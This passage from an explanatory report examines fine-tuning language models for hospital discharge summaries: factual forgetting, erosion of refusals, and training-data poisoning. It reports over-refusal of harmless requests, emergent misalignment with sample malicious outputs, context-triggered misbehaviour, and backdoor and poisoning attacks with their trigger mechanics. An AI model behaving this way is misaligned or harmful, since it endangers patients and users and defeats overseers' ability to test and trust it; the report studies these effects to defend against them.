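The hospital's tool always has the chart in its input, so the condition with documents is the closer parallel. Fine-tuning still improved the DRAFT model, which already had its documents, probably because the two projects taught different things. Medical training gave MedGemma more knowledge, which matters less when the input already contains it. The DRAFT team taught its model to distinguish a supplier's evidence from the text of a standard and to ignore irrelevant passages, a skill that more documents would not have supplied. Experiments on how models absorb new facts give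 further reason to treat knowledge and skills separately.

### What happens when fine-tuning teaches new facts

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that shaped this debate. PaLM 2, a long-outdated Google model, had to answer simple questions such as "Where is Paris located?" from memory.

First they had to establish which facts the model already knew. They put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they recorded the answer it considered most probable and 16 more drawn at random from its probabilities, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four categories, a scheme they call SliCK:

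- HighlyKnown: the most probable answer is right with all ten sets of examples.
- MaybeKnown: the most probable answer is right with some sets and wrong with others. Asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model sometimes gave Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan.
- WeaklyKnown: the most probable answer is never right, but the right one turns up among the random draws.
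- Unknown: the right answer never appears.

About 36% of the facts in their collection were Unknown. They built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts and fine-tuned the model on each. They then tested it on facts that were in none of the sets, so it could answer only from what it had learned in pre-training. A fall in the test score therefore meant that fine-tuning had damaged the model's access to that knowledge.

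The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test score peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. At that point, where early stopping would end training, the Unknown facts had done almost no harm, since training without them gave nearly the same score. By 50 passes, the model had learned every example and its test score had fallen, with a larger drop when the share of Unknown facts was higher.

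Gekhman and colleagues summarised this with a linear regression, which explained 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the whole training set. U is the same fraction for Unknown examples. If half the training set is known and half is Unknown, and the model has learned all the known examples but none of the Unknown ones, K is 0.5, U is 0, and the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.65 = 40.55%. If the model then learns the Unknown half as well, U rises to 0.5 and the prediction falls to 36.4%, which slightly more than cancels the gain from learning the known examples. For this mixture, Gekhman and colleagues measured 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 passes. Both predictions are about 2.4 points too low, but the predicted drop of 4.15 points is very close to the measured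 drop of 4.2.

The average drop was only a few points, but some losses were much heavier. When the training set contained only Unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at early stopping to 55.8% after 50 passes. The model got many questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly every time. Learning these Unknown facts also did little to help it with others, as its accuracy on Unknown test questions never rose above about 3%.

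Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6% against 40.5% for training only on HighlyKnown facts, apparently because it taught the model to produce answers it had learned only weakly. When the answer to each Unknown training example was replaced with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Over the whole test, right answers fell from 43% to about 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. That may be a good trade for a discharge summary, if a blank field prompts the doctor to check the chart.

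### Why old facts suffer, and how to protect them

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in open-weight models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known well before training. Its accuracy on these rose to 93% in the first pass or two, as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed high throughout, so the drop in this experiment came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

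Kaplan and colleagues tested a remedy called self-distillation. They fine-tune the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the format, and keep a frozen copy as a "teacher". The model then trains on the full data with an added penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions:

L = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_task is the usual loss for predicting the next token. L_distill is the average, over the token positions in each batch, of

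τ² · KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student)

Here p_teacher and p_student are the two models' probabilities for the next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all possible tokens of p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student). It is zero when the two models' probabilities are the same and grows as they diverge. The temperature τ controls how sharply both sets of probabilities concentrate on the most likely tokens, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

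The two parts of the loss conflict on new facts because the teacher has never learned the answers. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, at a similar pace, and the drop in accuracy on old facts shrank to about 2 points. A heavier penalty protected old facts better but slowed the learning of new ones.

Another remedy is to stop the model from learning new facts. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and store much of the model's knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers. The model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept nearly all the old ones. The table shows each method's final accuracy on the small Qwen model.

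| Method | New facts learned (%) | Old facts still correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Standard, known facts only | not applicable | 95.8 |

The LoRA row in the table matters to hospitals because many would choose that method for its low cost. Although LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, accuracy on the old facts fell nearly ten points from its peak. Limiting changes to the model's predictions protected the old facts, while penalizing changes to its weights did little better than standard fine-tuning.

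The evidence for training only the attention layers is inconsistent. A table in the paper's appendix shows that training the whole attention block works well, but the appendix also states that limiting training to this block is not enough and that only one of its components may change. A team should test this method on its own model before relying on it.

Real training data is less tidy than lists of facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 below with self-distillation and 0.9 below with attention-only training. Compared with the model before any fine-tuning, accuracy was only 2.6 points lower after standard fine-tuning and was higher after either of the other two methods. Self-distillation did not reduce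 the quality of the responses, but attention-only training lost some of the improvement.

Learning that one town is in Greece can make a model forget that another is in Italy. One explanation is that training on answers the model has no basis for teaches it to guess. Gekhman and colleagues favoured this explanation in 2024, because training on Unknown facts about places also harmed answers to unrelated questions, such as who founded a company. The model may also run out of capacity to store facts, or new facts may overwrite old ones that it stores in a similar way.

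To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Half of the experiment used names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. The other half used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. If it were learning to guess, or running out of capacity, both kinds should have lowered its accuracy on known facts by similar amounts. With a million invented facts, that accuracy fell 39 points when the names were realistic. With identifiers, it fell between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million.

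They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a realistic name with pieces of an identifier. With 10,000 facts for each kind of name, the loss was 2.1 points for pure identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for the intermediate names, and 10.3 for realistic ones. The loss was larger for names that more closely resembled those of real cities inside the model before any training, so a developer could in principle estimate the danger in advance.

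A simplified model of memory shows why resemblance would matter. Suppose that the network represents each place as a list of numbers, its key k, and retrieves a country by combining that key with its stored weights. A training step on a new place changes the score of a country y for an old place by

change in score = η · a_y · (k_new · k_old)

where η is the size of the training step and a_y depends only on the answers involved. The last factor, the product of the two keys, is large when the places have similar representations. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece. An identifier's key has little in common with Milan's, so the same push hardly reaches it. An old fact survives if its correct answer led by a wide enough margin beforehand. This fits another of their results: in models of 7 and 8 billion weights, MaybeKnown facts lost 18–19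 points and HighlyKnown ones 11–12.

This is good evidence that interference causes most of the forgetting in that experiment, but it does not fully rule out the behavioural explanation. The test with invented names used only questions about which country a place is in, and it does not explain why training on places made answers about founders worse in the 2024 study. Both effects may contribute, in proportions that vary with the data.

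If interference is the main cause, teaching a model new facts is especially difficult in medicine, because related drugs are deliberately given names with the same ending. Enalapril, lisinopril and ramipril, for example, belong to one family but have different doses. Kaplan and colleagues did not test drug names, but these names look more like Bergadena than like a random identifier. A hospital that fine-tuned its model on the dose of a new drug in this family could disturb what the model had learned about the others.

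All these experiments used small models that answer without working through the problem first. A reasoning model might recover a fact that a direct answer misses, or detect an inconsistency in its first answer. The loss was smaller at 7 and 8 billion weights than at 1.5 billion, though three models are too few to establish a trend. This limitation matters less for hospitals than for users of the largest commercial systems. The projects in Seoul and by Rodrigues and Lopes fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the size at which Kaplan and colleagues measured a loss of 11–12 points.

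### What a hospital should teach its model

A hospital has good reason to fine-tune a model for format and task. The model can learn the hospital's section order, medication list layout and abbreviations, and it can learn to copy a dose exactly as the chart gives it. None of this requires new medical facts. The DRAFT result and the instruction-following gains that Tanwar and colleagues measured both suggest that fine-tuning teaches these things well.

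Facts that change, such as the hospital's list of approved drugs or a revised dosing guideline, belong in documents that the model receives with the chart. A pharmacist can read a document and correct it the same afternoon, whereas correcting a fact in the weights means retraining the model and testing everything again. In MedMeta, giving the model documents also improved accuracy more than training it on medical data did.

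Keeping new facts out of the training data is difficult because old discharge summaries often contain things the doctor learned on the ward that nobody wrote in the chart. If a summary lists a drug that the chart does not mention, training on the pair rewards the model for naming drugs without support. The pharmacists who correct the old summaries should therefore remove every statement that has no source in the chart, even if it is true.

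Sorting every statement with SliCK would take a lot of computation, at 170 answers per fact, and Gekhman and colleagues warn that the method needs adapting before it can handle long texts. As a precaution that takes less computation, a team can collect a few hundred medical questions that the base model answers correctly every time and ask them again at intervals during fine-tuning. If the score falls, the team can stop early or add self-distillation. These questions test only knowledge, so they would not reveal whether fine-tuning has also weakened the model's refusals and other safeguards.

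Domain data may still bring a real benefit. The Qwen-based model gained several points on exam questions, and MedGemma had an advantage when it worked from memory. A tool that suggests diagnoses could benefit more than one that summarises a chart, because the right document for a diagnosis may be hard to find. But these comparisons don't show how much of the benefit comes from the medical content and how much from general practice in following instructions.

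An experiment on a current open-weight reasoning model could separate the two. It would start four versions from the same weights and give every trained version the same amount of training:

1. the base model, with instructions and a few worked examples in its prompt;
2. the base model fine-tuned to summarise long files from another field, such as insurance claims, in a fixed format;
3. the base model fine-tuned on the hospital's summaries, after pharmacists had removed every statement that the chart did not support;
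4. the base model fine-tuned on the same summaries without corrections.

The team would run versions 3 and 4 with and without self-distillation, and every version with and without the hospital's drug list in the input. It would repeat each training run several times, because the order of the examples alone can change the result. The test charts should come from a later period and include some from another hospital. Pharmacists who did not know which version had written a draft would count invented drugs, wrong doses and missing allergies. A separate test would cover facts that the base model stated correctly before fine-tuning.

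The experiment would have to be large. If 2% of the base model's drafts contained a dangerous error and fine-tuning halved that rate, the team would need about 2,300 charts per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both versions on the same charts might reduce that number.

If version 3 made clearly fewer errors than version 2, the curators would have the evidence they lack that training on medical data improves accuracy on this task. If the two did equally well, the hospital could teach the format with harmless text instead of patients' records. The difference between versions 3 and 4 would show how much the pharmacists' corrections affect accuracy. If version 1 did as well as the others once it had the drug list, improving accuracy would not be a reason for the hospital to change the weights.

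## Whether a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can damage a model's safeguards as well as its factual knowledge, because both are stored in the same weights. Developers normally add the safeguards after pre-training, by training the model to refuse harmful requests and to give honest, considerate answers. If the model is then fine-tuned on a hospital's records, which contain no harmful requests, it sees no examples of refusal, and every example rewards it for doing what the prompt asks.

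Qi, Zeng and colleagues were the first to show, in 2023, that models fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless instructions complied with more harmful requests than before (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that several teams have since found severe losses of safety after training on only 100 harmless examples. Filters for toxic content can't remove these examples because nothing in them is toxic. Some harmless examples do more damage than others. In an experiment described in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), the damaging ones were those whose representations inside the model resembled those of harmful texts. This may be the same kind of interference that made invented towns with realistic names displace real ones.

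"Safety" in these studies mostly means refusing harmful requests, which is much narrower than keeping patients safe. A program that only turns charts into drafts will rarely receive one, though a staff member might ask it to leave a mistake out of the record. This safeguard matters more in a tool that talks to patients.

### Medical models under persistent questioning

The clearest evidence on medical fine-tuning comes from *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The team took 67 Japan Medical Association guidelines, on matters such as informed consent and end-of-life care, and had language models write questions that invite a doctor to break them. They then built three-turn conversations around these questions. A typical conversation opens with an innocent question, moves to an ambiguous request framed as research or fiction, and ends with an openly harmful request. Each model tested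 answered 2,345 conversations. Two other language models scored every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and the team averaged the two scores. An answer that scores 1 or 2 contains dangerous or unethical content and no refusal.

Two of the medical models, both called II-Medical, are fine-tuned versions of general Qwen3 models in the same test. At 8 billion parameters, the general model scored 5.60 and the medical one 4.50. At 32 billion, the scores were 6.40 and 4.85. Each average covers about 7,000 answers, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Three people also scored 327 answers by hand, and the automatic scores came within two points of theirs 76.5% of the time, which is accurate enough to compare models but not to judge a single answer.

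But both pairs come from one developer, so they are evidence about only one training recipe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports mixed effects from other recipes. The UltraMedical models, one of which Keng and Sun studied, were consistently safer than their base models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

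Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, found a similar spread when they audited public variants of two small models. Individual fine-tunes ranged from 18 points safer than their base to 14 points less safe, on a 100-point scale. Eight variants of a 1-billion-weight Llama model scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the official instruction-tuned version, or 3.1 points lower if the one variant that is the raw pre-trained model is excluded. Four fine-tunes of a small Qwen3 model were slightly safer than their base on average, but they refused far more harmless requests. Over-refusal is also a fault in a hospital, because a ward treating an overdose patient can't use a tool that refuses to summarise the admission.

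### Bad training data and misbehaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning can also leave a model's refusals intact but make it harmful in other ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security holes and didn't warn about them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, meaning malicious or otherwise contrary to what its developers intended. For example, it praised Nazi ideology and suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while the newer GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, gave them about 50% of the time. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

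Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. The security holes alone therefore can't explain the result, and Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters. Their models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals would have missed the problem. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore reports refusal and misalignment separately.

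The 20% figure is probably too high. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the team had picked the eight questions because they produced interesting answers, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights.

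Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models misaligned. This is partly because the test includes questions about harming people, on which a model trained to be careless with patients will naturally do badly. Only seven also became less truthful on general questions. But the effect does extend beyond medicine. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time to prompts from outside its training domain.

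Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the training early. In the code experiments, affected models had learned 93% of the task on average before misalignment appeared. With medical advice, it appeared after 39%, too early for stopping to help much. Starting with a better-behaved base model also offers little protection. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that four models with different pre-training all became misaligned after this kind of fine-tuning, including those that had behaved best beforehand.

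### How far a hospital's errors resemble these data

In most of these experiments every training answer was bad, often in ways no honest doctor's would be, whereas a hospital's errors are scattered among correct records. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) mixed correct health advice with subtly wrong advice. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the examples were wrong. At 5% the model still passed the test, but an internal feature that responds to quotations from villainous characters was already more active. A real project can reach 5% by accident, as the DRAFT assessors found when they checked their training answers.

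Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also varied the share of wrong health answers, but the threshold can't be determined from their paper. They write in the abstract that 10–25% incorrect data badly damages performance in the specialist field, but in the results section they call the effect insignificant.

The kind of error in the training data also matters. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. When the model was trained on mildly wrong mathematics, 4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% when it was trained on the most absurd mathematics. The more strongly the model had favoured the true answer before training, the higher the rate was.

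Most errors in medical records are at the mild end. If a record says a patient took 325 mg of aspirin rather than 81 mg, the wrong figure contradicts little the model has learned, because either dose is consistent with general medical knowledge. Even the 4% may be close to the background rate. *Position* (2026), a paper sceptical of this research, reports rates of 4.5% and 5.9% after training on unusual but non-malicious preferences, such as aesthetic ones.

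Fine-tuning on revised guidelines may put a model's safeguards at more risk than fine-tuning on accidental errors. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also trained the model on false versions of 12 news events. Misalignment was greatest where the model still internally favoured the true version after learning to state the false one. They argue that the model would not distinguish a correct update from a false one if the update contradicted its earlier training, as a new dosing rule might. This is an inference, because all the contradicting claims in their experiment were false. For 11 of the 12 events, misalignment was lower when the training text described a coherent world in which the claim was true than when it told the model to assert the claim. The possible risk from correct updates is a further reason to keep dosing rules in documents rather than in the weights.

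Honest, scattered mistakes therefore seem unlikely to make a discharge-summary model malicious, though none of these experiments used real hospital errors. Clustered errors are more worrying. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, and only those, contained poison. With 20% poisonous recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The poison was deliberate, but if one clinic's template had repeated the same serious mistake for years, a model trained on its records might likewise pass general tests yet misbehave on that clinic's charts.

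### Lost safety or lost ability

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that some reported losses of safety are really losses of ability. They fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks and then asked them 1,840 safety questions. Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content, judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers it judged harmful before fine-tuning and after training on each task.

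| Model | Before | Mathematics | Science, with reasoning | Science, one-letter answers | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The two alarming figures, 48.7 and 35.8, come from models trained on one-letter answers. Models trained this way often answered the safety questions with a single letter too, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. In the other three tasks, the rate rose in seven cases and fell in five. All the large falls were in the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, which had the worst score before fine-tuning.

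The objection partly applies to JMedEthicBench. The smaller II-Medical model scored only 39% on the Japanese medical licensing examination, so some of its low-scoring answers may have been muddled rather than dangerous. The larger model scored 67% but lost more safety than the smaller one, which is hard to explain by incoherence. Han and Takahashi's Llama variants lost about twice as many points on general ability as on safety, so the two losses may share a cause.

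The objection mostly does not apply to emergent misalignment. Researchers usually exclude incoherent answers from the count, and Wang and colleagues cite a 14-billion-weight model that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were coherent. The exception is their own experiment with human-written text, which is probably the closest match to hospital records. Those models became broadly misaligned only if they had also become slightly incoherent or if the original model was already slightly misaligned.

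### Repairing a model during or after training

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, try to protect refusals during fine-tuning. They argue that the information behind a refusal is spread over many weights, so freezing some of them leaves the rest exposed. Their method, WSR-Tune, first concentrates that information. For each chosen weight matrix W, the developer does the following:

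1. Run the safety-trained model on harmful prompts paired with refusals, and record the inputs that reach W as the columns of a matrix H.
2. Decompose HHᵀ into UΣUᵀ. The columns of U are directions, sorted by how strongly the safety examples use them.
3. Rewrite the weights in these new coordinates as W̃ = WU. This changes how the weights are expressed but not what the model computes.
4. Measure how sensitive the loss on the safety examples is to each entry of W̃, and freeze the most sensitive 10%.
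5. Fine-tune the remaining entries on the new task.

When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on school mathematics in the ordinary way, 20.8% of attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded. With WSR-Tune, 6.9% succeeded, and accuracy in mathematics fell from 41.2% to 39.0%. Freezing the sensitive weights without the change of coordinates lowered the success rate to 9.2%, so most of the benefit came from the freezing. On Gemma 2, a newer model, WSR-Tune lowered the rate only from 5.4% to 5.0%. Kim and colleagues counted any reply that didn't open with a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even nonsense, but they report that the advantage persisted when a language model judged the replies.

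WSR-Tune cannot help a hospital that downloads a model somebody else has already fine-tuned. Han and Takahashi designed their Safety Direction Adapter for that case:

1. Run harmful and harmless prompts through the official, safety-trained version of the base model, and record its internal state just before it starts to answer.
2. Subtract the average state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction, v.
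3. For each chosen weight matrix W, compute a correction ΔW = λv(vᵀW).
4. Add the correction to the same matrix in the fine-tuned model.

For an input x, the matrix's output changes from Wx to Wx + λv(vᵀWx). The part of the output along v grows by the fraction λ, which is 0.2 in the main tests, and the rest stays the same. This strengthens the fine-tuned model's response to a harmful prompt, which makes a refusal more likely.

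The patch requires no training, and the same patch can be used on every fine-tune of a given base model. It raised the Llama variants' safety score by about 8.5 points, more than they had lost, but barely changed their general ability, which had fallen by 9.5 points. The Qwen3 fine-tunes also became safer, but with a larger loss of ability and a larger increase in refusals of harmless requests than the Llama variants. Han and Takahashi used fixed test prompts and do not claim that the patch withstands attackers who adapt to it.

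Other repairs can make a model worse. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts LoRA corrections after training. Even at its safest setting, it left the larger Qwen3 model less accurate on the science task with reasoning (68% against 78%) and slightly less safe.

WSR-Tune and the Safety Direction Adapter both target refusals, and neither team tested its method on emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated emergent misalignment in their insecure-code model by training it on about 120 correct examples. But Dubiński and colleagues gave similar models up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour and found that the models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled code.

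### Tests that every version needs

Fine-tuning does not always weaken safeguards, but nobody can yet predict how a given fine-tune will affect them. Test results for the base model are therefore weak evidence about the hospital's version, and Adelard's advice on revalidation applies to safeguards as well as to accuracy. A repair changes the weights again, so the hospital must test the repaired model too.

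The hospital can ask the base model and each adapted version the same questions, and have someone read a sample of the answers to separate harmful replies from nonsense. The questions should include harmless requests that look alarming, such as the overdose summary. Because misbehaviour can depend on context, many prompts should also use each clinic's own chart formats. If a model misbehaves on 1% of one clinic's charts, testing it on 300 charts from that clinic gives a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once.

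Such tests will still miss a fault triggered by a cue that nobody tried. Checking the dose against the pharmacy record could catch a wrong dose, because that check does not depend on the model's weights.

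## Where the training data came from, and what faulty data does

Tests of an adapted model can miss hidden faults, so a hospital might want to examine the training data too. Someone would first have to establish what the data were, and the effort is worthwhile only if faulty data does real damage.

### Medical misinformation in the base model's data

Data poisoning means placing false or harmful material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used for pre-training. They replaced a small share of the text with medical misinformation and trained models from scratch on the result. Clinicians then judged the models' passages on medical topics without knowing which model had written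 each one.

Replacing 0.001% of a model's training tokens with misinformation made it significantly more likely to write something harmful. This was the smallest share that had a significant effect, according to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. The model had 4 billion parameters and trained on 104.7 billion tokens, so the misinformation came to about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 articles of the team's average length.

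The corrupted models scored as well as the clean ones on the public tests that developers normally use for medical models, including MedQA. One likely reason is that these tests cover all of medicine, while the misinformation concerned a few topics. Models this small also probably do little better than guessing on the harder exams, so a drop in their scores would be hard to detect.

Alber and colleagues tried to repair the damage with a cautionary prompt, retrieved abstracts, and fine-tuning on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful output. This is weak evidence against retrieval in particular, because the search returned only nine different abstracts and the models had no training in following instructions or using documents.

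Screening the output worked better, catching 91.9% of the harmful passages. GPT-4 first breaks a passage into simple claims, each made of two medical concepts and a relation, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". A program then looks for the closest match in a knowledge graph, a database of 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relations between them compiled from the biomedical literature. If the graph does not contain the claimed relation, the program flags the claim.

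The screen's false alarms are a serious problem. Of the passages it flagged, 80.3% were harmful, and it classified 78.1% of all passages correctly. Together, the three figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. If 20 of a hospital's 1,000 drafts were harmful, a screen with these rates would catch 18 of them and raise about 550 false alarms. It would also miss the wrong aspirin dose, because the graph doesn't record what a particular patient takes.

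Alber and colleagues judged 7 of The Pile's 22 parts open to tampering because nobody properly reviews what users put there. Collections of published papers supply most of The Pile's medical content, but the web crawl still adds a significant share. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) concluded that public discussion pages make poisoning feasible across the web. They also developed a way to estimate how much planted text survives a developer's filtering, which earlier work had ignored.

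### Why a fixed number of documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, that a larger training set did not dilute the effect of poisoned documents. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

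The main experiment tested a simple behaviour, in which the model wrote gibberish when a particular string of characters appeared in the prompt and wrote normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The team did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive the safety training that developers normally add.

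This doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model a false medical fact. Honest documents don't contain the trigger, so nothing in the clean data contradicts what the poisoned documents teach, but a false claim about a drug has to compete with every true statement about the same drug. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued a model's pre-training on mixtures of true and false versions of the same facts. More than 55% of the answers changed from true to false, but only when false versions made up at least half of the mixture.

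The Alber experiment does not contradict this, because its 0.001% is a share of the whole corpus, and the share of false text on the affected topics must have been much higher. Names of specific medicines are among the rarest medical terms in The Pile, so a small number of documents could make up much of a model's training text about one drug. None of these studies measured how many documents that would take.

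In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) apply such findings to hospitals. They argue that the most likely attacker is an insider whose ordinary job includes adding to records, and that 100–500 bad examples could be enough to poison a model. They estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, partly because privacy law limits how records can be compared across patients and institutions. These estimates are for hypothetical attacks, and the paper presents no documented incident.

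People can find faulty data more easily in a hospital's small dataset than in the training data of a base model. If 250 of 20,000 summaries are bad (1.25%), a pharmacist who reads 240 chosen at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad summary, and will notice it if the fault is visible on the page. A reader would need to read nearly 1.9 million random passages from the training data of the 13-billion-weight models to have the same chance.

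### From a false fact to a wrong decision

False training text can affect a model without any trigger, and asking the model directly about the false fact measures the effect poorly. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, for instance that Berlin is the capital of France. Each model then took part in a game in which a fixed program had to pick a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to seven questions of the form "Is the capital one of these four cities?" The program's decoding rule could correct one wrong answer.

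After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct comparisons. But the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained the same way on true statements. Its overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because a mixture of true and false answers can make it pick a third city.

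The reverse also occurred in a 1.5-billion-weight model with half as many false statements. The model still ranked the true capital above the false one in 15 of 33 cases. These cases appeared undamaged, but they accounted for 12 of the 18 games in which the program switched from the true capital to the false one.

Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair a poisoned model by training it on the true statements. Its direct answers recovered to at least 96.4% correct, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never been trained on the false statements reached 88.4% after the same extra training. This result comes from one model and three runs. When the false statements had been added alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7%, so the damage is not always this severe. Still, a hospital that finds a systematic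 error in its training data would do better to start again from the base model than to train the correction on top.

The second part of the study used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 people for arson. In fact 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from a model trained on the posts, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 included the number 183, so searching for it would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

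Asking the discharge-summary model for the usual dose of a drug is therefore not an adequate test. Someone has to check the drafts it writes from charts. Most of the models in the study had fewer than 10 billion weights, which is also the size hospitals have been fine-tuning.

### Faults that nobody planted

Most faulty data in a hospital will not come from an attacker. Alber and colleagues class Project Gutenberg, a library of books from before 1919, as safe from tampering, but note that its medical information may be out of date. Modern guidance also goes out of date, and old versions stay on the web and in old records. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the effects this can have in cancer care, where a model may get a tumour's stage wrong and so change the treatment, or recommend a treatment that current guidelines no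 longer support. It may also cite evidence for the old treatment that was valid at the time, which makes the error harder to spot.

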